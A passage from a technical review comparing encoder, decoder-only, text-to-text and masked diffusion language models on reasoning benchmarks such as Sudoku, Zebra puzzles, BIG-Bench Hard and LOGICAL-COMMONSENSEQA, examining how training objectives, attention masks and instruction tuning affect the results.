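| 94 billion | 81.8 | 75.3 |

This would be expected if the extra predictions help most early in training, when the model has learned little. It also suggests using the two tasks in sequence. With the total fixed at about 100 billion tokens, a model that used causal training for the first quarter and masked training for the rest scored 83.8, compared with 82.6 for masked training throughout.

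The researchers then trained finished models on 52 billion more tokens with masking. The model that had started with causal training overtook the one trained only with masking. The table shows this result beside Ettin's.

| | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 610 million | Ettin, 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Causal training first | 100 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Masked training afterwards | 52 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
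| Masked share of all training | 34% | 2.4% |
| MNLI, causal then masked | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| MNLI, masked throughout | 83.3 | 91.3 |

Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's small training budget, at which causal training still benefits from its early lead. That may explain part of the disagreement, but the gain from a causal first quarter was about one point at both 28 billion and 100 billion tokens, so it did not fade over the measured range.

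The share of masked training explains more. In the smaller study, the switched model was also far behind (78.2 against 82.9) when masked training made up about 5% of the total, but it caught up at around 22%. Ettin's 2.4% was probably too little to undo 2 trillion tokens of causal training. If so, the two results are compatible, though it remains unclear how a model would do after trillions of tokens of each objective.

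Some details also differed. Ettin's retrained encoders predicted each masked token from the position before it, to stay close to causal prediction, and only 15% of tokens were masked. The absolute scores are not comparable, because Weller and colleagues tried 160 fine-tuning settings per model and allowed longer training.

A causal phase can help even a fully trained encoder. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted ModernBERT and its French counterpart to medical text. One version used masked training throughout. The other used causal training first, then masked training for a tenth as long. Both versions used the same data and computation. The causal phase raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points in French and 0.3 to 0.8 in English, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers froze the lowest eight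 layers during that phase. The tests involved classifying medical documents and finding names in them, so it is unknown whether deduction would also benefit.

### Writing by repeated unmasking

A masked diffusion model is a transformer with two-way attention that learns to predict masked tokens, as BERT does. Unlike in BERT, the masking rate for each training text is drawn at random between 0 and 100%, so the model learns to predict anything from a single missing token to the whole text. On average, it predicts half the tokens.

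This training allows the model to write. Generation starts with the prompt followed by nothing but blanks, and then repeats three steps:

1. The model predicts every blank at once, using the prompt, the tokens already filled in and the vectors at the other blanks.
2. A rule selects one blank or a few, usually those where the model is most confident.
3. The chosen tokens become permanent, and all other predictions are thrown away.

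In a small Sudoku, each row must contain the numbers 1 to 4. In one row, the third cell is given as 3, and the columns allow 1 or 2 in the first cell, 2 or 4 in the second, and only 2 in the last.

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | _ _ 3 _ |
| 1 | _ _ 3 2 |
| 2 | 1 _ 3 2 |
| 3 | 1 4 3 2 |

The last cell is the easy one, and the others follow from it. A decoder-only model has to write the first cell first. It can still get the row right, since all the clues are in the prompt, but it has to work out the last cell in one pass through its layers before it writes anything.

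Unmasking takes more computation because the model processes the remaining blanks again at every step. Filling in several blanks per step is faster, but the model then chooses those tokens independently of each other.

### The cost of training on every kind of blank

Masked diffusion models need far more training than next-token models to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters on the same corpus. At a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, a standard masked diffusion model needed 12.8 times the computation of a next-token model. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated 16 times, but it scored the models on filling in blanks in random order, which is not how people use them. The 2026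 study got 17.8 times with that scoring method.

The model needs less compute if it writes in blocks from left to right and unmasks repeatedly only within each block. With blocks of 32 tokens, the factor was 9.6 for a decoder-only network and 7.8 for one with a separate encoder for the finished text. With blocks of 4 tokens and an encoder, it was 3.0. A text-to-text design is therefore more efficient for this task, although almost all large diffusion models use a single stack.

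The next-token models also had the highest average on eight standard tests, none of which measures deduction. Two studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that masked diffusion eventually overtakes next-token training when text is scarce and models train on it repeatedly.

### Sudoku and logic puzzles

The results are very different on puzzles. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a next-token model with 42 million parameters solved 9.7% of easy Sudokus. A similar model that also learned the order in which to fill the cells solved 87.2% of the easy ones and 32.6% of the hard ones. The paper's diffusion model, which works with continuous vectors instead of blanks, solved 94.2% of the easy ones and 72.4% of the hard ones with 6 million parameters.

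Order matters just as much for masked diffusion. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Kim and colleagues raised a trained model's Sudoku accuracy from under 7% to about 90% in 2025 by changing only the order of unmasking. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model solved 76.6% of puzzles when it followed a human expert's order and 91.8% when it followed an order learned by a small added network.

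*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that next-token models solved no Sudokus at 22, 67 or 134 million parameters, while diffusion models improved with size. It concludes that next-token models have a structural deficiency. The result does show that a sixfold increase in size didn't help them. But a next-token model that solves 87% of easy puzzles after learning a good order still has one-way attention, so the fixed order in which the models write their answers explains the failure better than one-way attention does.

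*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) has the most informative comparison, between small models of the same size trained on the same puzzles. The Zebra puzzles are of the same type as those in ZebraLogic. In Countdown, the model must combine five numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
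|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, one-way attention | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| Left to right, two-way attention, trained to predict all remaining tokens | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Masked diffusion, most confident first | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

Masked diffusion outperforms the alternatives in every comparison when it fills in tokens in the best order, but it does worse than an ordinary next-token model on Zebra puzzles when the order is random. Bidirectional attention and training to fill in blanks are therefore not enough on their own to outperform next-token prediction.

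The model in the second row reaches almost ten times the ordinary model's Sudoku accuracy without a flexible order. It writes from left to right but learns to predict all the tokens still to come. Because it differs from the ordinary model in both its mask and its training task, He and colleagues ran a further test on 36 × 36 Sudokus. They kept the two-way attention and the blank positions but trained the model to predict only the next token. Adding more blank positions then made the results worse, whereas with the full training task it made them better, so in this test the training task mattered more than the mask.

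The blanks seem to serve as working space. When the researchers prevented blanks from attending to each other in a diffusion model, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles. The added full stops described earlier did not help ordinary models, which are not trained to use such positions.

Large models show a similar pattern, but the comparisons are much less controlled. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters solved 78 of 100 Sudokus without training on them, and a Qwen3 model with 80 billion solved 63. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the diffusion model Dream solved 9 and Qwen3 solved none. The paper infers that architecture matters more than scale, but the models also differ in training data, and the prompt forbade written reasoning, which would have helped the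 next-token models most. Dream's developers started from the weights of a next-token model of the same size, so that model is a better comparison. According to the survey, the two perform about equally on standard tests, but Dream does clearly better on Sudoku and Countdown.

### Mathematics and reasoning in words

The advantage is smaller in mathematics word problems and depends on the type of diffusion. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained several kinds of model with 1.7 billion parameters. A uniform-state diffusion model, which starts from random words instead of blanks and can revise any of them, did best on GSM8K. It beat the next-token and masked diffusion models, although it was worse at predicting text. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a slight tendency for uniform diffusion to do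 better on reasoning tests and masked diffusion to do better on knowledge tests. One possible reason is that a masked model cannot correct a token once it has filled it in.

Letting a model write in any order can even be a handicap in ordinary prose. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) found that diffusion models could solve a wider range of reasoning problems when they had to write from left to right. It attributes this to words such as "therefore" and "since", where an argument can branch in several directions. A model that fills in easy tokens first leaves these words until last, and by then the surrounding text has determined the direction of the argument. This cannot happen in Sudoku, because each puzzle has only one solution.

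When a prompt requires the answer before the reasoning, a next-token model must write the answer before it has generated any reasoning steps. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), next-token models lost much of their accuracy on such prompts, while masked diffusion models largely kept theirs because they can fill in the reasoning steps before the answer.

In the oldest and closest of the matched comparisons, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained a masked diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters on the same data as TinyLlama, a next-token model of the same size. Each model did better on four of the eight language-understanding tests. The diffusion model was competitive with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K, but that comparison again mixes the effects of architecture with those of size and training data.

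## Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can change which design looks better. After pretraining alone, decoder-only models answer prompts better than text-to-text models. After the same instruction tuning, text-to-text models perform about as well as decoder-only models of equal parameter count, and usually better when they have twice as many parameters. Much of their gain comes from two-way attention over the question, which often improves decoder-only models too when added. None of these comparisons tests deduction on its own. The closest test is BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed suite in which only some tasks are logical.

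### What a model learns from instructions

A pretrained model has learned to continue text. Given the Batman problem and the question "Is Batman friendly?", it may add a second question, as if continuing a school exercise. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer in the form the prompt asks for and to recognise a task from a short description. Tuning collections often include reasoning problems too, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Only practice on these problems could make the model better at logic, but learning to follow the answer format and recognise the task also raises its score on a logic test.

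Developers sometimes mix instruction data into pretraining. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) pretrained a family of encoders on text that was 2.5% instruction data, and the encoders could then handle multiple-choice questions without any tuning. A model described as untuned may therefore have already seen many instructions, as the Ettin models had.

An encoder-only model can follow instructions if the answer fits into one blank. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, tuned ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the FLAN collection. Of FLAN's 396 million examples, 120 million have a one-token answer. The researchers kept 20 million of these after removing test material and limiting the largest datasets. The model filled in a blank at the end of each task, for example with "B". It scored 43.1% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. That was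 93% of the score of a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters.

Scores varied by six points depending on the details of the tuning, which is more than many of the gaps between designs reported below. Training only on answers gave 37.1%, and adding ordinary fill-in-the-blank examples gave 41.8%. The best version came from a programming error that gave every blank in the added examples the same meaningless label. Clavié and colleagues repeated this result with several random seeds and suspect that the useless examples prevent overfitting.

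A model that answers with one token also has no room to write out its reasoning, and more pretraining may not help it much. Park and colleagues tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder on multiple-choice questions at several stages of its pretraining. Its accuracy levelled off, while a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder kept improving. The two models had different training data, and none of the six tests measured deduction.

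### Flan-T5 and the untuned decoder

Researchers applied instruction tuning to both text-to-text and decoder-only models from the start. In 2021, Sanh and colleagues tuned a large T5 on many datasets to make T0, while Wei and colleagues tuned a decoder-only model to make the first FLAN. T0 outperformed decoder-only models about ten times its size. Wang and colleagues' 2022 comparison of architectures used eleven tests where guessing scores about 42%. They report that T5 scored 43.2% on these tests before instruction tuning and 62.5% after it.

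Google then made Flan-T5 in 2022 by tuning T5 on a larger FLAN collection. Clavié and colleagues summarise the results as substantial gains for the larger versions and much smaller gains for the smallest. Google kept MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard out of the training data, so gains on those tests can't come from training on the same questions.

Flan-T5's results show that instruction tuning can make up for a large difference in size, so comparing it with an untuned decoder-only model provides poor evidence about architecture. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tuned 8-billion-parameter text-to-text and decoder-only models on FLAN. Without solved examples in the prompt, the tuned text-to-text model averaged 59.7%, while the decoder-only model averaged 31.1% before tuning and 58.3% after. Giving the decoder-only model the same tuning therefore reduced the gap from 28.6 points to 1.4.

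Tuning also roughly made up for an eightfold difference in size in this study. A tuned decoder-only model with 1 billion parameters averaged 43.7% without solved examples in its prompt, while the untuned 8-billion-parameter decoder-only model averaged 43.4% with them.

### Three designs and two kinds of pretraining

In 2022, Wang and colleagues pretrained six models and tested them before and after the same tuning. They compared a decoder-only model with one-way attention, a decoder-only model with a prefix mask, and a text-to-text model. One version of each design was pretrained to continue text, and the other to fill in short runs of hidden tokens, which made up 15% of the tokens. Tuning used the T0 training data and lasted for 13 billion tokens, compared with 168 billion for pretraining.

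The eleven T0 tests mentioned above cover sentence inference, word meanings, pronouns and the choice of a plausible continuation. The EleutherAI set is broader, with about thirty tests on which guessing averages about 33%. It includes LogiQA, but the paper reports only the average score across all the tests.

| Design | Pretraining task | T0 tests, before | T0 tests, after | EleutherAI tests, before | EleutherAI tests, after |
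|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, one-way | causal | 42.4 | 51.4 | 44.2 | 50.4 |
| Decoder-only, prefix mask | prefix | 41.8 | 54.0 | 43.5 | 48.9 |
| Text-to-text | prefix | 41.7 | 45.8 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| Decoder-only, one-way | masked | – | 50.3 | – | 47.1 |
| Decoder-only, prefix mask | masked | – | 55.2 | – | 51.0 |
| Text-to-text | masked | – | 60.6 | – | 51.3 |

Before tuning, the ordinary decoder-only model has the highest score on both test sets, although no model scores much above chance on the T0 tests. The masked models have no final scores at this stage because they scored close to chance in earlier checks. After tuning, the text-to-text model with masked pretraining scores highest on both sets and leads the ordinary decoder-only model by 9.2 points on the T0 tests.

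The text-to-text design alone does not explain this lead, since the text-to-text model with prefix pretraining ranks last both before and after tuning. The best pretraining task depends on the design. Switching from prefix to masked pretraining adds 14.8 points on the T0 tests for the text-to-text model but only 1.2 for the decoder-only model with a prefix mask, and the one-way model does slightly worse with masked pretraining than with causal.

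The three masked models give the clearest comparison of designs. Two-way attention over the input raises the T0 score from 50.3 to 55.2, and moving to a text-to-text model raises it to 60.6. The move to text-to-text also increases the parameters from 4.8 billion to 11 billion, so the gain could come from the extra size. The same move adds only 0.3 points on the EleutherAI tests.

The text-to-text model's lead did not depend on long pretraining. When Wang and colleagues tuned it halfway through pretraining, it scored 56.5 on the T0 tests, more than any other combination reached at the end. They also found that this model, which was pretrained on masked text, did not need practice at continuing text before it could follow instructions. At an early stage of pretraining, it scored 53.7 after tuning alone and 52.6 after practice followed by tuning. With practice alone it scored 39.1, which is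 below guessing.

The choice of tests affects the ranking. The decoder-only models did better on the EleutherAI set mainly because of particular tasks, especially LAMBADA, which tests next-word prediction. Three of the EleutherAI datasets also appear in the tuning data, so training on them could explain part of the improvement on that set.

### From 150 million to 8 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues tested each design at one size. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used five and matched the two designs on parameters. After pretraining on 1.6 trillion tokens of the RedPajama corpus, they tuned every model on FLAN, with training only on the answers. These are average scores on 13 tests:

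| Parameters | Text-to-text, untuned | Decoder-only, untuned | Text-to-text, tuned | Decoder-only, tuned | Decoder-only, tuned with two-way attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26.5 | 26.2 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| 1 billion | 27.8 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 43.7 | 50.1 |
| 2 billion | 30.9 | 35.3 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 38.8 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| 8 billion | 35.1 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

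Only the untuned models' prompts included worked examples. When tested without examples, the untuned text-to-text models scored between 18% and 20% at every size, so making them more than fifty times larger barely helped. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the prompts suited these models badly. They also suspect that the decoder-only models led before tuning because the tests resembled their pretraining task, not because they were more capable.

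Instruction tuning almost removes the difference. The text-to-text models lead at four sizes and trail at 2 billion parameters, with an average lead of 1.0 point. With solved examples in the prompt, they lead at three of the five sizes, by 1.6 points on average. These small differences are weak evidence, because the leader varies with size and the researchers reported the best result for each tuned model. Performance is about equal at the same parameter count, but the text-to-text models are more efficient because they need only about half as much computation.

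How well a model predicted text was a poor guide to its performance after tuning. The 8-billion-parameter text-to-text model and the 4-billion-parameter decoder-only model predicted text about equally well. The decoder-only model scored 3.7 points higher before tuning, but the text-to-text model scored 5.1 points higher afterward.

Results also varied by task, which the averages don't show. After tuning, the text-to-text models did much better on ANLI, a set of sentence-inference problems written so that earlier models would get them wrong, while the decoder-only models did better on the science questions in ARC. Ettin had a similar pattern, with encoders ahead on MNLI and decoders eventually ahead on ARC. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is closer to deduction than recalling science facts is, but it seldom takes more than one step. The 13 tests included BIG-Bench Hard, but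 the paper shows those results only as curves, without exact scores.

These results also weaken one of the conclusions from 2022. Prefix pretraining had left the text-to-text model in last place then, even after tuning, but here text-to-text models with prefix pretraining caught up with decoder-only ones. They had nearly ten times as much pretraining and 19 times as many tuning steps as the 2022 model, and either difference could explain why prefix pretraining was less of a handicap.

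### Changing only the mask

Using two-way attention over the input during tuning improves the decoder-only model by 4.1 points on average (last column of the table). The model improves at every size and always beats the text-to-text model. With solved examples in the prompt, the average gain is 3.0 points, but the model with 4 billion parameters loses 1.3 points. The change adds no parameters, so this is good evidence that the attention mask matters.

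Wang and colleagues had found almost no effect from the same change. They tuned a one-way model with either mask after 219 billion tokens of causal pretraining. The scores were 52.1 and 52.0 on the T0 tests, and 51.3 and 52.3 on the EleutherAI tests. When they used two-way attention and masked training for the last 51 billion tokens of pretraining, the T0 score rose to 54.9. The two studies probably disagree because the later one tuned for 190,000 steps, while Wang and colleagues' 10,000 may have been too few for a model that had always used one-way attention to learn to use two-way attention.

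More recent experiments mostly favour two-way attention:

- *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models to choose an option in a single pass, without written reasoning. Two-way attention over the prompt helped at four of five sizes, by up to 2.4 points, with the same data and starting weights. Repeated runs differed by 0.2 to 0.7 points, so the largest gains are probably real. At two of the sizes, the change affected only 8 of 32 layers.
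- *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) tested models that had learned both causal and masked prediction. Switching to a prefix mask at test time improved most of them by more than one point, with no further training.
- Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2024), in *Bitune*, processed the prompt with both kinds of attention during instruction tuning and combined the results. Scores rose on common-sense and arithmetic tests, although the method also adds some trainable parameters.

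*Project Ariadne* (2026), which generates routes for making chemicals, is an exception. It found no overall benefit from a prefix mask and kept one-way attention. The benefit may depend on how much a task requires the model to relate parts of the prompt to each other. Deduction problems require a lot of this, and a prefix mask did help the models in an earlier section that were trained specifically on deduction.

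### Gemma as a text-to-text model

*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* gives the most detailed results on BIG-Bench Hard. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues converted the decoder-only models Gemma 2 2B and 9B into text-to-text models, then instruction-tuned them and trained them on human preferences, following the original Gemma 2 recipe. In names such as "9B-2B", the encoder's size comes first. The BIG-Bench Hard prompts included three solved examples, while the number ranged from zero to eleven across the tests in the average score.

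| Model | BIG-Bench Hard, before tuning | BIG-Bench Hard, after tuning | Average of 11 tests, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.2 | 44.8 | 39.0 |
| 2B-2B | 51.9 | 57.5 | 46.1 |
| 9B-2B | 51.6 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.9 | 72.0 | 59.6 |
| 9B-9B | 74.7 | 76.4 | 64.5 |

After tuning, the text-to-text models lead on BIG-Bench Hard by 12.7 points at 2B and 4.4 points at 9B, while needing about the same computation to run as the originals. This is a substantial improvement for a user limited mainly by computation.

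The paper emphasises that the text-to-text advantage grows with tuning. At 2B, the average lead is 1.8 points before tuning and 7.1 after, but the two averages cover different tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, the lead at 2B was already 11.7 points before tuning, and the lead at 9B fell from 5.8 to 4.4 points after tuning.

Six tests have detailed scores from before and after instruction tuning: BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. The text-to-text model's average lead across these tests rises from 7.8 points to 8.6 at 2B, and from 4.1 to 4.5 at 9B. The increase at 2B is due entirely to MMLU, where the text-to-text model was 5.1 points behind before tuning and 11.7 ahead afterwards. For reasoning and programming, most of the advantage came before instruction tuning, from the conversion and the extra pretraining that went with it.

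Replacing the 2B encoder of a text-to-text model with a 9B encoder (the 9B-2B model) raised the MMLU score before tuning from 46.8 to 60.3, but left the BIG-Bench Hard score unchanged. Replacing the 2B decoder as well raised BIG-Bench Hard from 51.6 to 74.7. The models were prompted to write out their reasoning, which the decoder produces, so a larger encoder may help with knowledge while the decoder limits multi-step reasoning. Another possible reason for the unchanged BIG-Bench Hard score is that the 9B-2B model had to learn the connection between its encoder and decoder from scratch, whereas the balanced models inherited theirs.

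### Attention, parameters and extra training

The 2B-2B model differs from Gemma 2 2B in having two-way attention over the input, about twice the parameters, and up to 2 trillion more tokens of pretraining. To measure the effect of two-way attention, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues trained another 2B-2B model whose encoder kept one-way attention.

| Model | Average before tuning | Average after tuning |
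|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| 2B-2B, one-way encoder | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| 2B-2B, two-way encoder | 49.7 | 46.4 |

(The two columns use different tests. The tuned Gemma score also includes training on human preferences, which the 46.4 does not. That extra step changed the two-way model's average only to 46.1.)

One-way attention in the encoder lowers the score by 4.1 points before tuning and 4.7 after. Both 2B-2B models have the same number of parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of the attention mask. The drop after tuning is close to the 4.1 points that decoder-only models gained from two-way attention in the other Google DeepMind study, although the two studies used different models and tests.

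After tuning, the one-way version still beats Gemma 2 2B by 2.7 points, so two-way attention accounts for 4.7 points of the total 7.4-point advantage. The other 2.7 points could equally come from the separate encoder and decoder, the additional parameters or pretraining. The study does not include a decoder-only Gemma with about 4 billion parameters and the same training, which would help to distinguish these causes.

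The scores of the two original Gemma models allow a rough estimate. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, list 4.4 billion parameters without embeddings for the 2B-2B model, including its cross-attention. Gemma 2 2B has 2.0 billion and scores 44.8 on BIG-Bench Hard after tuning, while Gemma 2 9B has 8.3 billion and scores 72.0. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, a decoder-only model with 4.4 billion would score

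44.8 + (72.0 − 44.8) × ln(4.4/2.0) / ln(8.3/2.0) ≈ 60

The 2B-2B model scores 57.5. On the average of all 11 tests, the same method gives about 50 for the hypothetical decoder-only model, compared with 46.1 for 2B-2B. By this estimate, the extra parameters are enough to explain the whole advantage, but the estimate is weak because its curve is based on only two points. For the smaller models in the study, the same method puts the text-to-text version slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes and slightly behind at the next size up.

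The estimate is consistent with the one-way ablation. Two-way attention clearly improves a 2B-2B model, but a decoder-only model with the same total number of parameters in a single stack might do just as well, using about twice the computation per token.

To control for extra pretraining, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B about three times as much extra training as the 2B-2B model received. This raised its average score before instruction tuning from 47.9 to 48.57, closing a little over a third of the gap to 2B-2B's 49.7. They conclude that the text-to-text structure plays a crucial role.

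The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The control does not remove the difference in parameters, and it covers only scores before tuning, where the gap was already small. These scores are weak predictors of scores after tuning. The one-way 2B-2B model was 2.3 points behind Gemma 2 2B before tuning and 2.7 ahead after it. Across the study's experiments, scores before and after tuning had an average rank correlation of only 0.42 among models of the same size, which was not significant. Ruling out extra pretraining as an explanation for the 7.4 points would require instruction-tuning the longer-trained Gemma too.

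A more informative control is a 2B-2B model that the researchers pretrained from scratch on 8 trillion tokens. It scored 47.1 before instruction tuning, slightly below Gemma 2 2B, and 43.9 after, 4.9 points above the tuned Gemma 2 2B. The advantage after tuning therefore does not depend on starting from a finished decoder-only model. However, the 2B-2B model has twice as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, so its size could explain the advantage.

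### Prefix language modelling and UL2

The conversion also needs a pretraining task with separate inputs and targets. The main Gemma experiments used prefix language modelling, with each text split in half. The alternative was UL2, a mixture of fill-in-the-blank tasks. The version in *T5Gemma 2* has five. Four hide 15% or 50% of the text in pieces that average between 3 and 32 tokens. The fifth hides one continuous piece covering three quarters of the text, which makes it similar to prefix language modelling.

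For the 2B-2B model, UL2 scored slightly higher before instruction tuning (50.1 against 49.7) but clearly lower after it (42.4 against 46.4). UL2 scored higher again (90.5 against 88.3) when the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with fixed labels. This matches the pattern in Ettin, where models with masked training did better at choosing an answer and models with causal training did better at writing one.

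The prefix version was also trained by distillation, learning from the probabilities that a stronger model assigned to each token, which confounds the comparison. *T5Gemma 2* partly separates the effects of the prefix task and distillation. At 1 billion parameters per stack, the average before tuning was 38.8 for prefix language modelling with distillation, 40.2 for UL2 with distillation and 39.8 for UL2 alone. UL2 thus scored higher than prefix language modelling, and distillation made little difference to it. No scores after tuning are available for these variants, so it is unclear whether the prefix task or distillation gave the earlier 2B-2B model its advantage after tuning.

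Attempts to combine prefix and UL2 training had mixed results. Averaging the weights of a prefix model and a UL2 model gave similar or much worse scores. Switching from UL2 to the prefix task for the last 10% of training lowered scores before instruction tuning but improved them afterward.

### T5Gemma 2

The next generation of converted models starts from Gemma 3. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues trained three sizes with UL2 on about 2 trillion tokens, and also made the design more economical by using one set of attention matrices for both the decoder's own text and the encoded input. This saved 6.5% of the parameters for a loss of about 0.3 points in a test on the older 2B-2B model. These are the BIG-Bench Hard scores, where each size refers to one stack:

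| Size | Gemma 3, before tuning | T5Gemma 2, before tuning | Gemma 3, after tuning | T5Gemma 2, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 23.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 34.6 |
| 1 billion | 28.3 | 28.5 | 36.3 | 59.2 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 43.7 | 71.7 | 75.0 |

In this comparison, the text-to-text model's advantage appears only after instruction tuning. At 4 billion parameters per stack, it goes from 7.2 points behind to 3.3 points ahead. At 1 billion, the two models start level and the text-to-text model finishes 22.9 points ahead.

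Parameter count explains less of this result than it did for Gemma 2. The 1B-1B model scores 59.2, while the same estimate as before gives about 52 for a decoder-only Gemma 3 with as many parameters. But the two families were tuned differently. Gemma 3 was distilled from a stronger model and then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. T5Gemma 2 had only a short round of distillation. This lighter tuning may not have put it at a disadvantage, because the choice of examples could matter more than the amount.

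The smallest Gemma 3 model's score falls from 23.6 to 10.0 after tuning. It is more likely that the tuned model gave answers in the wrong form, or that the test procedure changed between the two stages, than that the model lost half of its reasoning ability, so these scores should not be read as measures of reasoning ability alone.

On harder tests, the advantage is smaller or absent. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a more difficult successor, the 4B-4B model scores 10.4 and Gemma 3 4B scores 8.7, but at the 1B size the decoder-only model leads by 7.2 to 6.3. On HiddenMath, a mathematics test, Gemma 3 4B leads by 35.1 to 28.8. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues expect reinforcement learning would improve their models considerably, but did not try it.

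### Training for long written reasoning

Leading models now go through a further training stage that teaches them to write long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes this stage as fine-tuning a model to produce a sequence of reasoning tokens, and cites evidence that it helps on logic tasks. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes such a reasoning mode, which Google added in the next generation of its open models. Researchers do not appear to have published a text-to-text model with comparable training, so whether the advantage persists after this stage is unknown.

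The advantage of text-to-text models probably shrinks as the written reasoning gets longer. Their two-way attention covers only the input, and a one-way decoder writes the output, so a smaller share of the work benefits from the encoder. A decoder-only model can also restate the premises in a convenient order as it reasons, which partly makes up for its one-way attention. The 9B-2B result is consistent with this, since a much larger encoder did not improve performance on BIG-Bench Hard when the 2B decoder had to write the reasoning.

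A text-to-text model might still make fewer mistakes in reading the problem, and an early misreading can spoil a long chain of reasoning. With the same computation, it could also write about twice as many tokens as a decoder-only model with the same total parameters. A fair test would apply the same reinforcement learning to a 2B-2B model, Gemma 2 2B with a prefix mask, and a decoder-only model with about 4.4 billion parameters, then compare them on problems with a known proof depth.

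## Prompted models against fine-tuned models

In many published rankings, the small encoder-only and text-to-text models were fine-tuned on the kind of question being tested, while the large decoder-only models were only prompted. On one 2026 benchmark, this difference explains the small models' entire lead. On FOLIO, fine-tuned models with under a billion parameters beat a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, but newer prompted models have since outscored the fine-tuned ones.

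### LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA

To build this benchmark, Junias and Pacheco took 4,999 everyday questions and had GPT-4o-mini write short answers to each. After filtering, every question had three plausible and four implausible answers. A program then joined the answers in pairs with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR. In a NEITHER/NOR question, the correct option pairs two implausible answers, such as "NEITHER public park NOR home kitchen" for "Where do you buy a glass of wine?". A fourth set mixes operators within one question.

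The table shows macro-F1 scores on the half of the test that people checked, with 250 questions per column. Macro-F1 is within about a point of accuracy here. DeBERTa is an encoder-only successor to BERT.

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | no | 80.9 | 70.9 | 13.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | no | 71.9 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 41.8 |
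| Flan-T5-base | about 250 million | no | 36.2 | 64.3 | 16.3 | 33.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | about 180 million | no | 27.2 | 23.1 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | about 180 million | yes | 87.6 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 82.4 |
| Flan-T5-base | about 250 million | yes | 92.8 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | yes | 93.6 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 91.5 |

On NEITHER/NOR, the fine-tuned DeBERTa leads the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama by 71.4 points and the fine-tuned Flan-T5 leads it by 75.8, with less than a hundredth of its parameters. Junias and Pacheco did not fine-tune that Llama, but they did fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter one, which scores almost the same when prompted. DeBERTa's lead over the smaller Llama can therefore be split into two parts:

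84.8 − 13.1 = (84.8 − 89.5) + (89.5 − 13.1)

71.7 = −4.7 + 76.4

The first part is the difference between the two models after both are fine-tuned, and the second is the effect of fine-tuning on Llama. Fine-tuning accounts for 107% of DeBERTa's apparent lead, because DeBERTa falls behind once Llama gets the same training. For Flan-T5, the split is 76.1 = −0.3 + 76.4, so fine-tuning accounts for practically all of its lead.

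A difference of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful with 250 questions. DeBERTa trails the fine-tuned Llama more consistently, by 5 to 9 points in every column. Its architecture may explain this, but so could two other differences: DeBERTa is the smallest of the three models, and it scored each option separately, whereas Flan-T5 and Llama received all four together.

### What fine-tuning taught the models

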